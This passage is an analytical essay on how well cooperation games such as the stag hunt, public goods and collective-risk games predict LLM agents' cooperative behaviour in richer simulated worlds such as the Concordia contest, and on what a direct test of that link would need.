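For AI agents, the first inference is the easiest to test, because the same models can play several games. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* did this with four open models, all now old: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. In a stag hunt with one agent per model, cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 per cent when each agent could send a single word before choosing.

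The researchers then allowed messages in a ten-round public goods game for four players, who could also pay to reduce one another's points. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 at first and later by 4.

| Factor | Contributions, without → with messages | Average payoff, without → with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 48% → 71% | 184.4 → 127.5 |
| 4 | 55% → 100% | 457.9 → 480.0 |

With the lower factor, messages made the agents cooperate more but earn less. According to the paper, agents that announced cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. The higher factor, which the paper describes as raising the stakes, also removes the dilemma. When the pot grows fourfold and four players share it equally, a player who contributes 1 token gets 1 token back, so players lose nothing by contributing and only have to agree. That makes the game more like the stag hunt, where messages had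 also worked. The effect on payoffs carried over to a game with a similar incentive, but not to one in which players were tempted to exploit each other.

The same study tested whether experience carries over. Agents played a series of games before the public goods game with punishment. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson, which the program added to the next prompts. The models did not change, so this was instruction rather than training in the usual sense.

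| Preparation | Average payoff in the final game |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| A three-round public goods game | 199.0 |
| Three games in random order | 182.0 |
| Three games in order of difficulty | 153.6 |
| The ordered games with neutral advice instead of lessons | 251.1 |

Compared with no preparation, the agents earned less after strategic lessons and more after neutral advice. The full series of lessons began with three-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which defection is the equilibrium, and the agents applied that lesson to a longer game with different rules. One DeepSeek agent defected in the first of ten rounds "to avoid being the sole cooperator", citing what it had learned in the earlier stages. After the strategic lessons, 62 per cent of the coded explanations showed this kind of pessimism, compared with fewer than 5 per cent after neutral advice such as "Consider your options carefully".

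The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Without messages or preparation, the agents earned 211.7 in this experiment and 184.4 in the one on communication, although the rules appear to be the same. That gap is nearly half the loss from the full series. The paper reports a cooperation rate of zero with either kind of advice, so the reported rate does not explain why neutral advice brought nearly 100 more points. Agents given neutral advice may have spent less on punishment.

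### The same game with one number changed

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* tests an even smaller step. Huynh and colleagues kept the rules of their collective-risk game and changed only the risk. Each of the six players starts with 40 units, and if the group contributes less than 120 over the ten rounds, there is a probability p that everyone loses what they have kept. If the group contributes exactly 120, each player keeps 20 on average, compared with an expected 40(1 − p) if nobody contributes. If players care only about the average outcome, reaching the target is therefore worthwhile for the group only when p is above one half.

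Five models played 3,950 games in all. The table gives each player's average contribution out of 40. The first two columns use the ordinary prompt, which does not state the player's goal. The prompt for the last three adds that only the player's own final payoff matters, and it describes the game more neutrally.

| Model | No risk | 10% and 90% risk combined | Goal stated: no risk | 10% risk | 90% risk |
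|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Under the ordinary prompt, every model except Grok contributed close to an equal share at every positive risk level. When people played this game in an earlier experiment, half of the groups met the target at 90 per cent risk, and none did at 10 per cent. A very cautious player might pay 20 units to avoid even a small risk, but all the models except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when there was no risk, which caution cannot explain.

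Most of these contributions hardly change with the risk level, so a researcher could predict them quite accurately at a new one. A group's success at 90 per cent risk therefore does not show that its members weighed the danger. In a separate question, Huynh and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna which choice paid more on average. The models mostly gave the right answer at each risk level, but their contributions stayed almost the same.

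Changing the partners had a larger effect. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. When a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Groups of Claude agents still reached the target after the same replacement, since they tended to contribute slightly more than they needed to. A model's success rate with copies of itself was therefore a poor predictor of its success in mixed groups, even with the same rules and prompt.

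Huynh and colleagues tested one game in English, with ten matches per condition. They did not show the agents the running total, so some of the wasted contributions may come from arithmetic errors.

### Simulated worlds

The second inference is from such games to settings where nobody gives the agent a list of moves. Sequential social dilemmas, which Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2017, were an early step toward such settings. In one of them, two agents move around a small grid collecting apples, and each can fire a beam that briefly removes the other from the game. No single action counts as defection, so the researchers compare whole policies, such as one that fires often and one that rarely does, and check whether the payoffs from pairing them form a social dilemma.

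Games in which players cooperate through many small actions are closer to ordinary conduct, but their results reflect skill as well as willingness to cooperate. An agent that seldom fires at others may be peaceful, or it may not have learned to aim. The Prisoner's Dilemma avoids this problem because every player can make either move equally well.

Melting Pot, a later benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, tests them with unfamiliar partners. The Concordia contest, held in 2024 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, applied that idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's five simulated settings: friends choosing a pub, haggling, state formation, collective action by workers, and a reality show. Agents say in ordinary language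 what they want to do, and a game master decides what happens and what each agent observes.

Smith and colleagues separate the rules of a setting from the population in it, so they can vary one and keep the other fixed. In resident mode, most players run the contestant's agent and a minority run a strategy chosen by the organisers. This tests whether cooperation among the agents survives a few outsiders. In visitor mode, the contestant's agent is in the minority and has to recognise and fit in with the other players' customs.

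Contestants submitted only the code around the language model, such as a memory or a routine for calculations, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger model. They developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers ranked the agents on unseen ones. The top five agents then played one another to decide the winner.

Some agents had moderate success in negotiation, but they struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Smith and colleagues conclude that the agents fell well short of the generalisation that reliable cooperation requires. The agents date from 2024, and current models may do better. Their weaknesses are still informative because a standard Prisoner's Dilemma has no moves for persuading a reluctant partner or rebuking someone who breaks a norm, so a model could cooperate in every round without being able to do either.

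The researcher has less control in the richer setting. A language model simulates the environment, so the same attempt can have different results, and the best possible play cannot be calculated from an equation as it can in the collective-risk game. The organisers also had to decide beforehand which strategies in each setting were cooperative, and they scored agents by the share of the population that played those strategies. They chose scenarios in which an agent can reach its own goal only by finding gains for others too, and told contestants so. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that an agent can find and secure such gains than that it would pass up a chance to exploit someone.

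*Cooperate or Collapse* falls between the two kinds of test because the agents talk freely but the fish stock follows an exact rule. GPT-4o did best in that game, yet groups of GPT-4o agents became less generous in Vallinder and Hughes' donation game. Model rankings may therefore carry over poorly from one game to another, although the two studies also differ in their prompts, payoffs and matching rules.

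### What a direct test would need

None of the AI studies described so far tests the same models on both small games and realistic agent tasks and then correlates the results, as Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez did with people. Such a study would need many models, because with 25 a correlation would have to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, and several models from one company are not fully independent. Each model would also need many matches and tasks, since a single favour is a poor measure of helpfulness in models as well as people.

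The third inference would still need checking even if that study found a strong correlation, because a realistic task in a test is still a simulation. A developer would have to compare test scores with records of what deployed agents did, including agreements they broke and harm they caused to people outside the transaction. The deployed agents should have the same instructions, tools and partners as in the test, because even a small change in instructions can change behavior. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, adding one statement of the goal cut two models' contributions at zero risk from about 20 units to almost nothing.

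### Games as tests of a mechanism

A common defence is that a small game tests a mechanism and need not predict anyone's behaviour. Levitt and List accept part of this in a footnote, where they exempt experiments that test a general theory because an artificial setting may be exactly what such experiments need. According to Kessler and Vesterlund, the economist Colin Camerer went further in his reply to Levitt and List, arguing that external validity matters for experiments meant to guide policy but not for those meant to uncover general principles.

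Kessler and Vesterlund disagree with Camerer on that point, since a general principle should also hold elsewhere. In their view, researchers running most experiments claim only that the direction of an effect will carry over, not its size. If cooperation rises when players can send messages, the researchers need not predict how much it will rise elsewhere, but they do assume that nothing outside the laboratory turns the increase into a decrease.

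Laboratory results can fail to carry over to the field. In an all-pay charity auction, every bidder pays, including those who lose. Theory predicted, and laboratory experiments found, that such auctions raise more money than other methods, but in field experiments they raised less. The laboratory work rested on the assumption that everyone would take part, and outside the laboratory many potential donors stayed away. Kessler and Vesterlund treat such failures as useful because they show what the original model left out. Al-Ubaydli and List, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, are more cautious and think strong conclusions must wait until more field experiments connect the laboratory with the settings of interest.

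The defence works best when a game refutes a general claim, because one clear counterexample is enough, however rarely the situation arises in practice. For example, if a model contributes to a shared goal even when the risk is zero, the claim that models contribute only in response to danger is false.

A simple game also works for a claim about the direction of an effect if researchers vary the conditions most likely to reverse it. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, messages increased cooperative moves in the stag hunt and at both multiplication factors in the public goods game. This supports the limited claim that such messages make these models cooperate more. The claim that messages make groups better off fails in one of the study's games. A developer who wanted to add a message channel to a trading system would therefore first have to find out whether honest agents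 could be exploited through it.

The defence does not apply when researchers use cooperation rates to rank models or decide which one to deploy. They are then predicting behaviour outside the game, so they need evidence from the setting the prediction is about.

Finding no effect in a small game is also weaker evidence than Kessler and Vesterlund suggest. They argue that a variable with no effect under controlled conditions is unlikely to have one in a more complicated setting. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about 20 units whether the risk was 10 or 90 per cent. When the prompt stated a goal, it contributed 7.7 units at 10 per cent risk and 20.1 at 90 per cent. A researcher who had tested only the first prompt might have wrongly concluded that the level of risk does not affect this model's contributions.
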